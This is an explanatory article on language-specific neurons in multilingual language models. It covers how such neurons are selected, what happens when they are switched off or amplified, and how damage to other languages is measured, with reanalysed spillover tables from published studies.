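# Side effects of switching off or amplifying language-specific neurons in multilingual language models

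## What are language-specific neurons, and how is damage beyond the target measured?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages with one shared set of weights. Although no part of the network is set aside for a particular language before training, researchers have found small groups of internal units, called neurons, that are much more active on text in one language than on text in others. Since 2024, several groups have tested what these language-specific neurons do by switching them off or turning them up while the model runs. Switching off the French neurons is meant to make the model worse only at French, and turning up the Chinese neurons is meant to make it answer in Chinese with its other abilities intact. In practice, the effects often reach further. The model gets worse at other languages, its output drifts into a language that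 nobody requested, and its reasoning or factual skill may fall.

Engineers care about these side effects because they want to use such interventions to stop models from answering in the wrong language. Researchers who study how models work use the side effects as evidence about whether any neuron is accurately described as a "French neuron". A neuron gets this kind of label when a selection method assigns it to one language or a few, which does not prove that the neuron does nothing else.

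### What a neuron computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Language-specific neurons are mostly in the feed-forward part, which holds about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

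In the older design, the feed-forward part multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to a vector of the original size. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Most recent models have a gated version, which Noam Shazeer introduced to transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and which, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted:

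$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \otimes xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\otimes$ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Neuron $j$ owns one column of $W_{\text{gate}}$, one column of $W_{\text{up}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{down}}$. The first column gives a gate value $a_j$, the second gives a content value $b_j$, and the row $d_j$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output in the amount $a_j b_j$. The whole layer is then a sum with one term per neuron:

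$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, b_j\, d_j$$

The usual interpretation of this sum comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which covers the older ungated design. In this interpretation, a neuron detects some pattern in the text and, when it finds the pattern, makes certain next words more likely.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) gives the gate function as $\text{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, where the sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An input of 2 gives 1.76, and an input of −2 gives −0.24, so a neuron with a negative gate input still adds a little of $d_j$ to the output. Most studies count a neuron as active when $a_j$ is above zero and inactive otherwise, which means that a neuron counted as inactive can still affect the output.

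### What switching a neuron off or up does to the layer

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution, usually by setting $a_j$ to zero. One term drops out of the sum and every other term in that layer stays as it was. Later layers do feel the change, though, because they receive a different input, and their own neurons may respond differently. Researchers ablate neurons in sets, commonly hundreds or thousands at once, so the quantity they measure is the joint effect of the set. (Zero is only the most common replacement value. Some studies substitute a neuron's average activation on other languages.)

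Amplification raises a neuron's activation, commonly in one of two ways. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) replaces each neuron's activation with its average on the target language. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) adds that average to the current activation. If a neuron averages 0.8 on Chinese text and its current activation is 0.3, replacement gives 0.8 and addition gives 1.1. If its current activation is 1.5, replacement lowers it to 0.8, while addition gives 2.3. Replacement also makes the activation the same for every token, which erases any information its variation carried. This is why Gurgurov and colleagues describe addition as less destructive.

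### Why anyone expected neurons for one language

The expectation came partly from an analogy with the brain. Tang and colleagues point to Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which support language in humans, and propose that models are similarly split into regions for general knowledge and regions for the vocabulary, grammar and idiom of particular languages.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Pythia, a family of small research models, and found a neuron that was active on French text and almost nowhere else. They argued that such neurons should exist. A model has to track far more features of text than it has neurons, so it must pack many features into overlapping combinations of neurons, and features that share neurons interfere with each other. The language of a passage affects the prediction of nearly every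 token in it, so a model may dedicate a whole neuron to a language to avoid this interference. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) includes neurons for French, German and Python code among the known neurons that detect a context.

A model that writes text must eventually choose words in a particular language, whatever processing comes first. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, therefore reason that models which generate text need more language-specific machinery than models which only encode it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, reached a similar expectation by decoding each layer's contents into words. Non-English questions looked non-English in the early layers, mostly English in the middle and non-English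 again at the end, so some part of the model must convert between languages.

These arguments give reasons to expect that some neurons matter more for one language than for others, but they don't imply that those neurons are exclusive to that language.

### LAPE: neurons active in few languages

The most widely used method for selecting language-specific neurons is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), from Tang and colleagues. It selects neurons from activation counts alone, without ablating any.

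1. Feed the model a large body of text in each language. Tang and colleagues took 100 million tokens per language from Wikipedia, in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.
2. For each neuron and each language $k$, compute the activation probability $p^k$, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
3. Divide each neuron's probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. Call the results $q^k$.
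4. Compute the entropy, $-\sum_k q^k \ln q^k$. It is low when the activity is concentrated in few languages and high when it is spread evenly.
5. Take the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores.
6. Require real activity. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, and a neuron belongs to language $k$ only if $p^k$ exceeds it. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, this threshold was 0.515, so a selected neuron had to be active on more than half the tokens of at least one language.

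The last step is necessary because a nearly dead neuron that responds only to one French token in a thousand has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Gurgurov and colleagues apply the activity filter before the entropy cut, so such neurons don't take up places in the lowest 1% and then get discarded.

A neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 60% of Japanese tokens and no tokens in the other five languages has normalised probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, so its entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. A neuron equally active in all seven languages would score the maximum, $\ln 7 = 1.95$, and one active in a single language would score 0. The Chinese-Japanese neuron is therefore toward the low end of the scale, and LAPE can classify it as language-specific. This is by design, since Tang and colleagues define their target as neurons that favour "one or two" languages.

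LAPE can rank a neuron shared by two languages as more specific than one that is much more active on one language than on any other. A second neuron might be active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 5% of the tokens in each of the other six languages. It is twelve times as active on Chinese as on any other language, but the six small probabilities add up, and its entropy is 1.23. The neuron that Chinese and Japanese share has lower entropy, so LAPE ranks it as more specific. Even a neuron split evenly between three languages, at $\ln 3 = 1.10$, ranks ahead of the mostly Chinese one. This is because entropy measures how few languages account for the activity, not how strongly one language dominates.

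Neurons that belong to more than one language aren't rare. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so a selected neuron belongs to one and a half languages on average.

The LAPE score also depends on which languages are in the sample, so a neuron active on Spanish and Portuguese appears specific to Spanish if Portuguese is left out. In addition, the above-zero rule ignores the size of the activation. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a neuron that is above zero in every language but takes clearly different values in each. LAPE does not select this neuron because its seven activation probabilities are similar. The paper's replacement method compares the full distribution of activations, including negative values,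 in each pair of languages, and sorts the neurons it selects into single-language and multi-language ones.

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with neurons shared between languages. It counts the languages in which a neuron's activation probability exceeds a threshold. A neuron is "language-specific" if it passes in exactly one language, "language-related" if it passes in several but not all, and "general" if it passes in all of them. Many neurons called language-specific in the 2024 studies would lose that label under this stricter definition.

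### PLND: neurons important to every document

Zhao and colleagues introduced parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), which measures a neuron's importance by how a layer's output changes when the neuron is removed. They use this measure because a neuron can be active without changing the output much.

1. Collect documents in one language. Zhao and colleagues took web text, between 20,000 and 180,000 documents depending on the language.
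2. Run a document through a layer and record the output vectors.
3. Remove one neuron by setting its weights to zero, run the layer again, and take the distance between the two outputs. That distance is the neuron's importance for that document.
4. Keep the neuron if its importance reaches a fixed threshold for every document in the collection.

The method is called "parallel" because it computes the importance of all the neurons in a matrix at once, using an approximation for some of the attention weights. Removing neurons one at a time would take too long.

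PLND, the method from Zhao and colleagues, counts any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in the attention part of the model as well as the feed-forward part. A PLND ablation can therefore remove pieces of attention that a LAPE ablation leaves intact.

More important for side effects, the selection rule does not compare languages. A neuron passes for French if it matters to every French document, even if it also matters to every Chinese one. A neuron that matters to all text would pass for every language. Step 4 does not exclude such overlaps, although researchers can subtract them afterwards, and Zhao and colleagues ran checks of that kind. These definitions suggest that PLND sets will cause more spillover than LAPE sets, but experiments have to confirm this.

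### Average precision: each neuron as a language detector

Kojima and colleagues adapt a method for finding neurons tied to particular word meanings. They treat every neuron as a classifier for the target language.

1. Gather texts in several languages. Kojima and colleagues took 500 in each of six languages, 3,000 in all. Label the target-language texts 1 and the rest 0.
2. For each neuron, average its activation over the tokens of each text, which gives one number per text.
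3. Rank the 3,000 texts by that number. At any cut-off in the ranking, precision is the share of texts above the cut that are in the target language, and recall is the share of all target-language texts that lie above it.
4. Compute the average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall.
5. Rank the neurons by average precision and take the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000.

A neuron that ranks all 500 French texts above the others has an average precision of 1. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to language scores about 0.17, because a sixth of the texts are French. One whose activation is equally high on French and Spanish texts and low on the rest scores about 0.5. Average precision therefore penalises neurons shared between languages in a way that LAPE does not, although a shared neuron is still selected when there aren't enough better ones to fill the quota.

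The bottom 1,000 are neurons whose activation is reliably *lower* on the target language than on the others. Kojima and colleagues include them because an unusually low activation also identifies a language. To steer a model toward French, they set all 2,000 neurons to their median values on French text, which raises some activations and lowers others.

Kojima and colleagues use yet another definition of a neuron. They count 1.36 million neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 in the same model. The larger figure matches the total number of outputs from all the weight matrices in every layer, including those in attention. Percentages such as "less than 1% of neurons" therefore can't be compared directly across these studies. From here on, "neuron" means one hidden unit of the feed-forward part, as it does for Tang and colleagues, unless a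 study defines it differently.

### How researchers measure the damage

The commonest yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The researcher gives the model real text and records, at each position, the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

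where $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Higher is worse. Some papers report the quantity inside the exponential instead, the average negative log-likelihood. The choice changes how the damage looks. If ablation takes one language from 5 to 10 and another from 50 to 100, the rises in perplexity are 5 and 50, but the rise in negative log-likelihood is 0.69 in both cases.

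To see damage beyond the target, researchers ablate each language's neurons in turn and test every language each time. The result is an impact matrix, with a row for each language ablated and a column for each language tested. The diagonal holds the intended damage. Every other cell holds spillover, meaning a change that the intervention causes in another language. (The word also covers changes in general abilities such as arithmetic, which need separate tests.) Here is an invented example, with rises in negative log-likelihood:

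| Neurons ablated | French text | Spanish text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

The spillover ratio is the amount a language loses when another language's neurons are ablated, divided by the amount it loses when its own are ablated. Spanish loses 0.40 when the French neurons are ablated and 0.80 when its own are, so its ratio is 0.5. For Chinese text under French ablation, the ratio is 0.05/2.00, or 0.025. Both numbers in a ratio come from the same column, so they concern the same language and the same test text. A language that the model already predicts badly therefore distorts the comparison less.

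The ratio has two weaknesses. It becomes very large when the loss on the diagonal is close to zero, which can happen for English, where LAPE finds few neurons (836 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages). It also doesn't adjust for the number of neurons in each set. If the French set is much larger than the Spanish one, some of the French set's spillover may just reflect its size.

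*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead condenses a whole matrix into one selectivity score. For each row, it takes the average damage to the target and the average damage to the other languages. It then sums each of these across the rows and divides the target total by the total for the other languages. A higher score means the damage is more concentrated on the targets. The invented matrix scores about 9, which looks good, but one pair of languages in it has a spillover ratio of 0.5. Single scores are convenient for comparing methods but poor at showing which languages are damaged.

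### The random control

Any intervention on thousands of neurons might do some harm just by disturbing the network. The standard check is a random control, in which researchers ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons and repeat the measurements. Tang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both include one, as do studies that borrow the design for other purposes, such as *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), whose matrix has cultures in place of languages. A single random draw could be unrepresentative, so *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) repeats the draw with five seeds.

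Ideally, the random neurons come from the same layers as the selected ones. Language-specific neurons often cluster near the beginning and end of a network, while neurons drawn at random from all layers would come mostly from the middle, where switching off the same number might do more or less harm. Zhao and colleagues ran the control with random neurons from the layers under test and again with random neurons from the whole model.

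Even a random control set matched by layer is a fairly weak comparison. LAPE selects only neurons that are often active, whereas a random set contains many that are barely active on any given text, and zeroing a value near zero changes little. If zeroing the selected set does more harm than zeroing the random one, the number of neurons removed doesn't fully explain the difference, but the extra harm could still come from removing highly active neurons, whatever their language. A stricter control would also match the random neurons on activity.

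### Polysemantic neurons and shared functions

Suppose that ablating the Chinese neurons also damages Japanese, and that the random control does nothing. There are at least two quite different explanations.

Some language-specific neurons are polysemantic, which Gurnee and colleagues define as activating for several unrelated features. In their smallest model, for example, one early-layer neuron was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A neuron in a multilingual model could likewise have one role in Chinese and an unrelated role in Japanese, because the network has more features to store than neurons to store them in.

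The other explanation is that the neuron has a single function that both languages need. For example, Chinese and Japanese share many written characters, so a neuron that helps produce those characters would be useful in both. The shared function could also be more abstract. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language-specific neurons move the model's internal representation from a shared space of meanings into a region specific to one language, and back. If the regions for two languages are close together, the same neurons could move the representation toward both.

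An impact matrix can't show whether a neuron serves one function shared by several languages or several unrelated functions, because either would produce the same number in a given cell. The pattern across cells gives a hint. Shared functions should produce spillover between languages with a common script, vocabulary or grammar, while unrelated functions should scatter the damage less predictably. Further evidence has to come from examining what the neurons respond to. Gurnee and colleagues face the same ambiguity with their classifiers, where a neuron that is active on every instance of a feature but also elsewhere may be polysemantic, or may detect something broader than the feature they had in mind. The distinction also depends on what counts as a single function.

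Showing that a neuron responds only to one language is even harder. The French neuron of Gurnee and colleagues also activates on French names in text that isn't French, though this arguably isn't an exception. But a neuron might have a second role so rare that it never appears in a random sample. Ruling that out would mean searching billions of tokens, including text where nobody would think to look for French.

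## Which other languages get worse when one language's neurons are ablated?

The best data on damage to other languages still come from one of the founding studies, in which Tang and colleagues zeroed each language's LAPE neurons in turn and measured the effect on the others. Their main models were LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, an older open model with a more even mix of training languages. LAPE selected 1% of the feed-forward neurons for all seven languages together, so ablating one language switches off much less than that. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the French set is about 6,100 of 2.29 million neurons, or 0.27%.

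Ablating one language's neurons raised perplexity mostly in that language, but it lowered the grades given to the model's answers in nearly every other language too. For a few pairs of languages, grades fell about as much in the other language as in the target language.

### Perplexity on Wikipedia text

Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on one million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all from after September 2022, so that neither LLaMA-2 nor BLOOM had seen it in training. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the large increases in perplexity were mainly in the language whose neurons were ablated, and they call the effects on other languages "negligible". They found similar patterns in BLOOM and in three other model families (OPT, Mistral and Phi-2). They single out Chinese and Japanese as an exception, because ablating either language's neurons also made the model worse at the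 other.

These matrices are heat maps of the absolute rise in perplexity, so they can look diagonal even when ablating one language's neurons does a good deal of damage to others. In an invented example, ablating the Spanish neurons raises perplexity from 6 to 60 in Spanish and from 6 to 12 in French. The rises are 54 and 6, so on a colour scale that runs up to 54 the French cell looks almost blank, even though French perplexity has doubled. In negative log-likelihood, the same rises are 2.30 and 0.69, and the French cell would be nearly a third as dark as the Spanish one.

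### Graded answers

In the other test, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answered open-ended questions from Vicuna, a set of test questions for chatbots, excluding those on mathematics and coding. GPT-4 translated them into each language and then graded the answers from 1 to 10.

The table below gives the change in average grade after each ablation, with the spillover ratio in brackets. The changes are calculated from the grades that Tang and colleagues published, which don't cover English.

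| Neurons ablated | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random set | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 (0.37) | −0.55 (0.37) | −0.06 (0.06) | −0.60 (0.45) | −0.55 (0.54) |
| French | −0.61 (0.33) | −1.69 | −1.22 (0.81) | −0.69 (0.72) | −0.57 (0.43) | −0.10 (0.10) |
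| Spanish | −0.79 (0.43) | −1.62 (0.96) | −1.50 | −0.56 (0.58) | −0.82 (0.62) | −0.30 (0.29) |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 (0.20) | −1.00 (0.59) | −1.02 (0.68) | −0.96 | −0.57 (0.43) | −0.12 (0.12) |
| Indonesian | −0.63 (0.34) | −1.09 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.56) | −0.49 (0.51) | −1.32 | −0.06 (0.06) |
| Japanese | −1.09 (0.59) | −0.50 (0.30) | −0.44 (0.29) | −0.21 (0.22) | −0.79 (0.60) | −1.02 |

Ablating one language's neurons makes the other language worse in all 30 off-diagonal cells. The average loss is 0.63 of a grade, a little under half the average loss of 1.39 when a language's own neurons are ablated.

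The effect is most extreme between French and Spanish. The French score falls from 4.19 to 2.50 when the French neurons are ablated and to 2.57 when the Spanish ones are. The Spanish score falls from 3.51 to 2.01 when the Spanish neurons are ablated and to 2.29 when the French ones are. On this measure, the neurons that LAPE labels Spanish are about as important for French as those it labels French.

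Ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowers Spanish to 2.49 even though the two languages are unrelated, so the shared Latin origin of Spanish and French doesn't fully explain the effect between them. Spanish and French each lost slightly more from the Vietnamese ablation (1.02 and 1.00) than Vietnamese itself did (0.96). The size of the set doesn't explain the harm either. The Vietnamese set is the smallest of the six, with 4,980 neurons, but ablating it harmed Spanish more than ablating the Indonesian set, which has 6,106.

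### How much of this could be noise?

Tang and colleagues do not report error bars, repeat runs or the number of questions behind each average. The only indication of noise is the random control, which changed the grades by between −0.17 and +0.26. Grades rose in three languages and fell in three, and the average change was close to zero.

If the largest of those random changes, 0.26, is the bar for a real effect, 25 of the 30 spillover cells clear it. The five that don't are all losses in Vietnamese or Japanese. So it's fairly safe to conclude that spillover exists in this model and is widespread, but small differences between cells mean little. The two French grades of 2.50 and 2.57 are indistinguishable, and nobody should make much of 0.59 against 0.68. (Measuring the losses from the random row instead of the unablated model changes the ratios only slightly. Spanish goes from 0.81 to 0.79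 under French ablation and from 0.68 to 0.64 under Vietnamese ablation.)

Random sets include many barely active neurons, so they may understate the general disturbance from removing a LAPE set. Some of the loss in every cell could come from that disturbance. But it should harm a given language about equally whichever set the researchers remove, whereas the losses in French range from 0.50 to 1.62. Much of the spillover must therefore depend on the pair of languages.

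The Indonesian column is less reliable than the others. It has the largest random change, and the unablated model answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time, compared with 87% for Chinese, so the average Indonesian grade includes answers in other languages. This may be why the column's ratios vary so little, staying between 0.43 and 0.62 for every set, including the Japanese one.

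### Why the grades look worse than the perplexity

The heat map is part of the explanation, but the tests also differ. Perplexity scores each token after correct human text, so an error at one position doesn't affect the next. When a model writes an answer, every wrong word stays in the context and can lead to more wrong words. A small increase in errors per token can therefore ruin a long answer.

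The grading scale also inflates the ratios. No answer can score below 1, so a French average of 4.19 can fall by at most 3.19, however badly ablation damages the model's French. Perplexity has no such limit. The grades therefore understate the heaviest damage, which is usually to the language whose neurons were ablated, so spillover to other languages looks larger by comparison. The true ratio is probably somewhere between the lower one from the heat maps and the higher one from the grades.

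Model size is a less convincing explanation. The most detailed heat map is for the 7-billion-parameter model and the grades are for the 70-billion one. But Tang and colleagues say that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language, so the larger one should show less spillover. Their counts don't clearly support that claim. Summed across layers, they give about 1.4 language labels per selected neuron in the smallest LLaMA-2 and 1.5 in the largest.

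### Ablating more and more French neurons

Tang and colleagues also widened the selection from 1% of neurons to as much as 10%, ablated the French ones at each step, and measured perplexity in all the languages. French got much worse, while the other languages, except Spanish, changed relatively little. They conclude that ablation mainly harms the target language and languages related or similar to it.

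This result shows that ablating French neurons harms Spanish in perplexity as well as in GPT-4's grades, so the spillover isn't just an artefact of the grading. It's weaker evidence about how spillover grows with the number of neurons, because selecting more neurons also changes the kind of neuron selected. The neurons that LAPE adds between 1% and 10% have higher entropy, meaning their activity is spread over more languages, so some growth in the damage to Spanish was to be expected.

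The perplexity results also differ from the grades for Vietnamese and Indonesian. Perplexity rose little in either language, even with the larger selections of neurons, but their grade ratios under French ablation were 0.72 and 0.43. The perplexity results therefore seem to reflect kinship between languages, while the grades seem to reflect a broader effect.

### Shared neurons

The simplest cause of spillover is that languages share some neurons, so ablating one language's neurons removes some of another's. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons belonged to both languages. They suggest this is because the two languages share written characters.

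But the spillover ratios for this pair are 0.54 and 0.59, about twice the overlap. The shared neurons may be more important than the rest. The labels probably also understate how much the languages share, because a neuron below LAPE's activity threshold of 0.515 in a language doesn't get that language's label. For example, LAPE could select a neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 40% of Japanese tokens and nothing else, and would label it Chinese only. Ablating the Chinese set would then remove a neuron that is active on 40% of Japanese tokens but isn't counted in the overlap.

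Gurgurov and colleagues used LAPE to count overlaps among 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, and in three other models. When they selected the lowest-entropy 1% of neurons, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons in Llama-3.1. That is about three-quarters of each language's set according to the paper's percentages, or a little over two-thirds according to the counts in its appendix. Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250. Romance languages also shared many neurons with each other.

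Ablating the Swedish neurons in this model therefore also removes most of the Danish ones, so Danish would probably get worse too. But these figures are only neuron counts, and Gurgurov and colleagues didn't publish an impact matrix that would show how much Danish loses.

Languages with non-Latin scripts had larger sets of neurons (681 for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan) and shared very few with Latin-script languages. Two pairs among the 21 languages help to separate script from descent. Russian and Polish are both Slavic, and Arabic and Maltese are both Semitic, but only Polish and Maltese use the Latin alphabet. If this pattern also holds within these pairs, the two languages in each share few neurons despite their common descent.

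### Descent, script or vocabulary?

French and Spanish have a common ancestor, a common alphabet and thousands of similar words, so that pair alone can't show which of these matters. The other languages in the grades are more informative. None of them is related to any other language in the table, yet their spillover ratios differ a lot depending on script:

| Pair of languages | Average spillover ratio |
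|---|---|
| French and Spanish | 0.89 |
| Other pairs of Latin-script languages | 0.58 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 0.57 |
| Pairs with different scripts | 0.28 |

Among unrelated languages, spillover is roughly twice as large when the two share a script. The gap is wider without the doubtful Indonesian column, at 0.61 for unrelated languages that both use Latin script and 0.25 for pairs with different scripts.

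Shared vocabulary seems to cause spillover mainly when the spelling is also shared. Vietnamese took much of its vocabulary from Chinese but now spells it in Latin letters. It loses almost nothing under Chinese ablation (0.06), and Chinese loses little under Vietnamese ablation (0.20). Japanese also borrowed heavily from Chinese but kept many of the characters, and its ratios are above 0.5. This evidence comes from only a few noisy cells.

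A more controlled test keeps the language constant and changes only the script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) took the same sentences in their native script and in romanised form (spelled in Latin letters). They ran LAPE separately on each version and compared the resulting sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, so identical sets score 1.

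The romanised and native sets had a similarity of about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. For two sets of equal size, 0.25 means that 40% of each set is shared. The Swedish and Danish counts from Gurgurov and colleagues give a similarity of about 0.52, so two languages with nearly the same spelling can share more of these neurons than the native and romanised forms of a single language do. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used slightly different models and different sets of languages.

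The low overlap could mean that the models don't understand romanised text and treat it as noise. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate both versions into English and scoring how close each translation was in meaning to a reference. With Llama-3-8B, Russian scored 0.75 in Cyrillic and 0.67 in Latin letters, so the model understood romanised Russian. But Hindi dropped from 0.72 to 0.42, and Japanese from 0.67 to 0.14. The check suggests that poor comprehension doesn't explain the low overlap for Russian and Bulgarian, but it remains a plausible reason for Japanese, Korean and Urdu.

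They also found almost no overlap between romanised text and English, and inferred that romanised text occupies its own region in the model. The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because LAPE finds so few English neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues found 61 in Llama-3.1, and even if all 61 were among the 781 Hindi neurons, the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.08. Comparing romanised text with Spanish or Indonesian would better test whether the Latin alphabet alone creates shared neurons.

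Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, reports what looks like the opposite result for Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Karne used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as many features, only a few of them active at once. In the Gemma 3 family, the same sentence in the two scripts activated strongly overlapping features, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The similarity for the same sentence across scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

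The two findings are compatible. Karne compared all the active features, many of which presumably represent the meaning of the sentence, while Verma and colleagues looked only at units that LAPE selected because they are active in few languages. A model could represent meaning similarly for both scripts and still have separate neurons for reading and writing each one. Serbian is also an unusually favourable case for finding shared features, since both scripts are common in everyday use, whereas software-romanised Japanese is rare. Karne ran no ablations, so the study doesn't show what the shared features do.

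### What the script ablations add

Verma and colleagues ablated each language's neurons but tested the effect only on text in that language. Their results provide evidence about what the neurons respond to, but don't directly measure how ablation affects other languages.

One experiment separated the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected only for the native Devanagari script from those it selected for both scripts, then replaced each group's activations with the average activations on English text. In Llama-3-8B, this multiplied Hindi perplexity by 7.7 for the Devanagari-only neurons, 1.06 for the neurons common to both scripts, and 0.95 for a random set the same size as the Devanagari-only group.

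Results were less clear in other models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same replacement of script-bound neurons cut perplexity to 0.31 times its normal value, which Verma and colleagues attribute to the model abandoning Hindi for English. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the neurons common to both scripts did more harm to Hindi, multiplying perplexity by 2.2, compared with 0.68 for the script-bound neurons. A mild effect also doesn't prove that a neuron is unimportant. If the neuron has the same average activation on Hindi and English, substituting one average for the other removes only its variation from token to token.

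Another experiment scrambled the order of words within sentences, which leaves the words and letters alone but destroys most of the grammar. The sets that LAPE selected before and after scrambling had a similarity of about 0.6, far higher than under romanisation. Zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected both times multiplied Hindi perplexity by 4.3 in Llama-3-8B and Chinese perplexity by 1.24, while English and French perplexity fell slightly. The neurons that dropped out after scrambling mattered much less. At least for Hindi and Chinese, then, the important neurons seem to respond to words and characters more than to sentence structure. (The corresponding Gemma-2-2B results are hard to use, because random sets alone multiplied perplexity by anything from 0.15 to 3.15.)

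Descent or grammar may still play a role. Verma and colleagues tested how well individual neurons predicted a language's family, syntax and sound system, and the neurons common to both scripts did best. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that related languages stay close together in the model's internal space even after researchers ablate 1,000 of the neurons that move representations toward an output language. Their closeness must therefore depend partly on something else.

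Some evidence also suggests that grammatical similarity affects whether ablation hurts or helps another language. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* examines models with a first and a second language. It argues that attention neurons carry over helpful structure from a similar first language and harmful interference from a distant one. If so, ablating these neurons should hurt the second language when the two languages are similar and help it when they are distant. The usual LAPE ablations leave these attention neurons intact.

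Most of this evidence fits the explanation that language-specific neurons respond largely to particular written words and pieces of words, so spillover is greater between languages that share more of them. A common script makes sharing possible and common descent increases it, so we would expect the most spillover between French and Spanish and some of the least between Vietnamese and Chinese. This doesn't explain why ablating the Vietnamese neurons hurts Spanish more than it hurts Vietnamese.

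### Do newer models show the same thing?

The closest replication is *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which ablated LAPE neurons in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In all four, ablating one language's neurons had "consistently minimal" effects on the other languages, and ablating random neurons had negligible effects. The six languages tested include German and Danish, which are related and share a script, so the experiment could have revealed spillover like that between French and Spanish.

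However, this study replicates only the perplexity half of the original result and does not grade any answers. It again measures the absolute change in perplexity, which tends to hide moderate damage, and its test text is cultural material such as proverbs, survey statements and social norms. The study is good evidence that the nearly diagonal pattern carries over to newer models, but it does not show whether their written answers in other languages would be damaged less than those of LLaMA-2.

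Newer models might behave differently. In LLaMA-2, many language-specific neurons are in the first two layers, where the model is still processing letters and fragments of words. In Llama-3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found relatively few in those layers and most between layers 17 and 28. The spillover among Latin-script languages in LLaMA-2 could be smaller in newer models if it came mainly from neurons near the input, but just as large if it came from neurons that help to choose output words.

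A newer selection method gives a very different pattern, even on an old model. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) traced the output of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 back to the neurons that contributed to it, and selected those whose contributions were unusually concentrated in one language. They switched off each language's neurons and measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. English accuracy fell from 45.8% to 34.8% without its own neurons and to 35.2% without the Vietnamese neurons, a spillover ratio of 0.97. Chinese accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points without its own neurons and by 6.5 without the Vietnamese neurons.

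Le and Li describe their neurons as selective for one language but not exclusive to it. That description is hard to reconcile with their results, because ablating the Vietnamese set does four times as much damage to Chinese as ablating the Chinese set does. A shared script can't explain this either, since the two languages are written differently. It seems more likely that the Vietnamese set includes neurons that the model needs in every language. Ablating LAPE sets of the same size hardly affected these tests, and ablating the Vietnamese LAPE neurons even raised Vietnamese accuracy slightly, from 37.2% to 38.3%.

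## Why does the model start mixing or switching languages?

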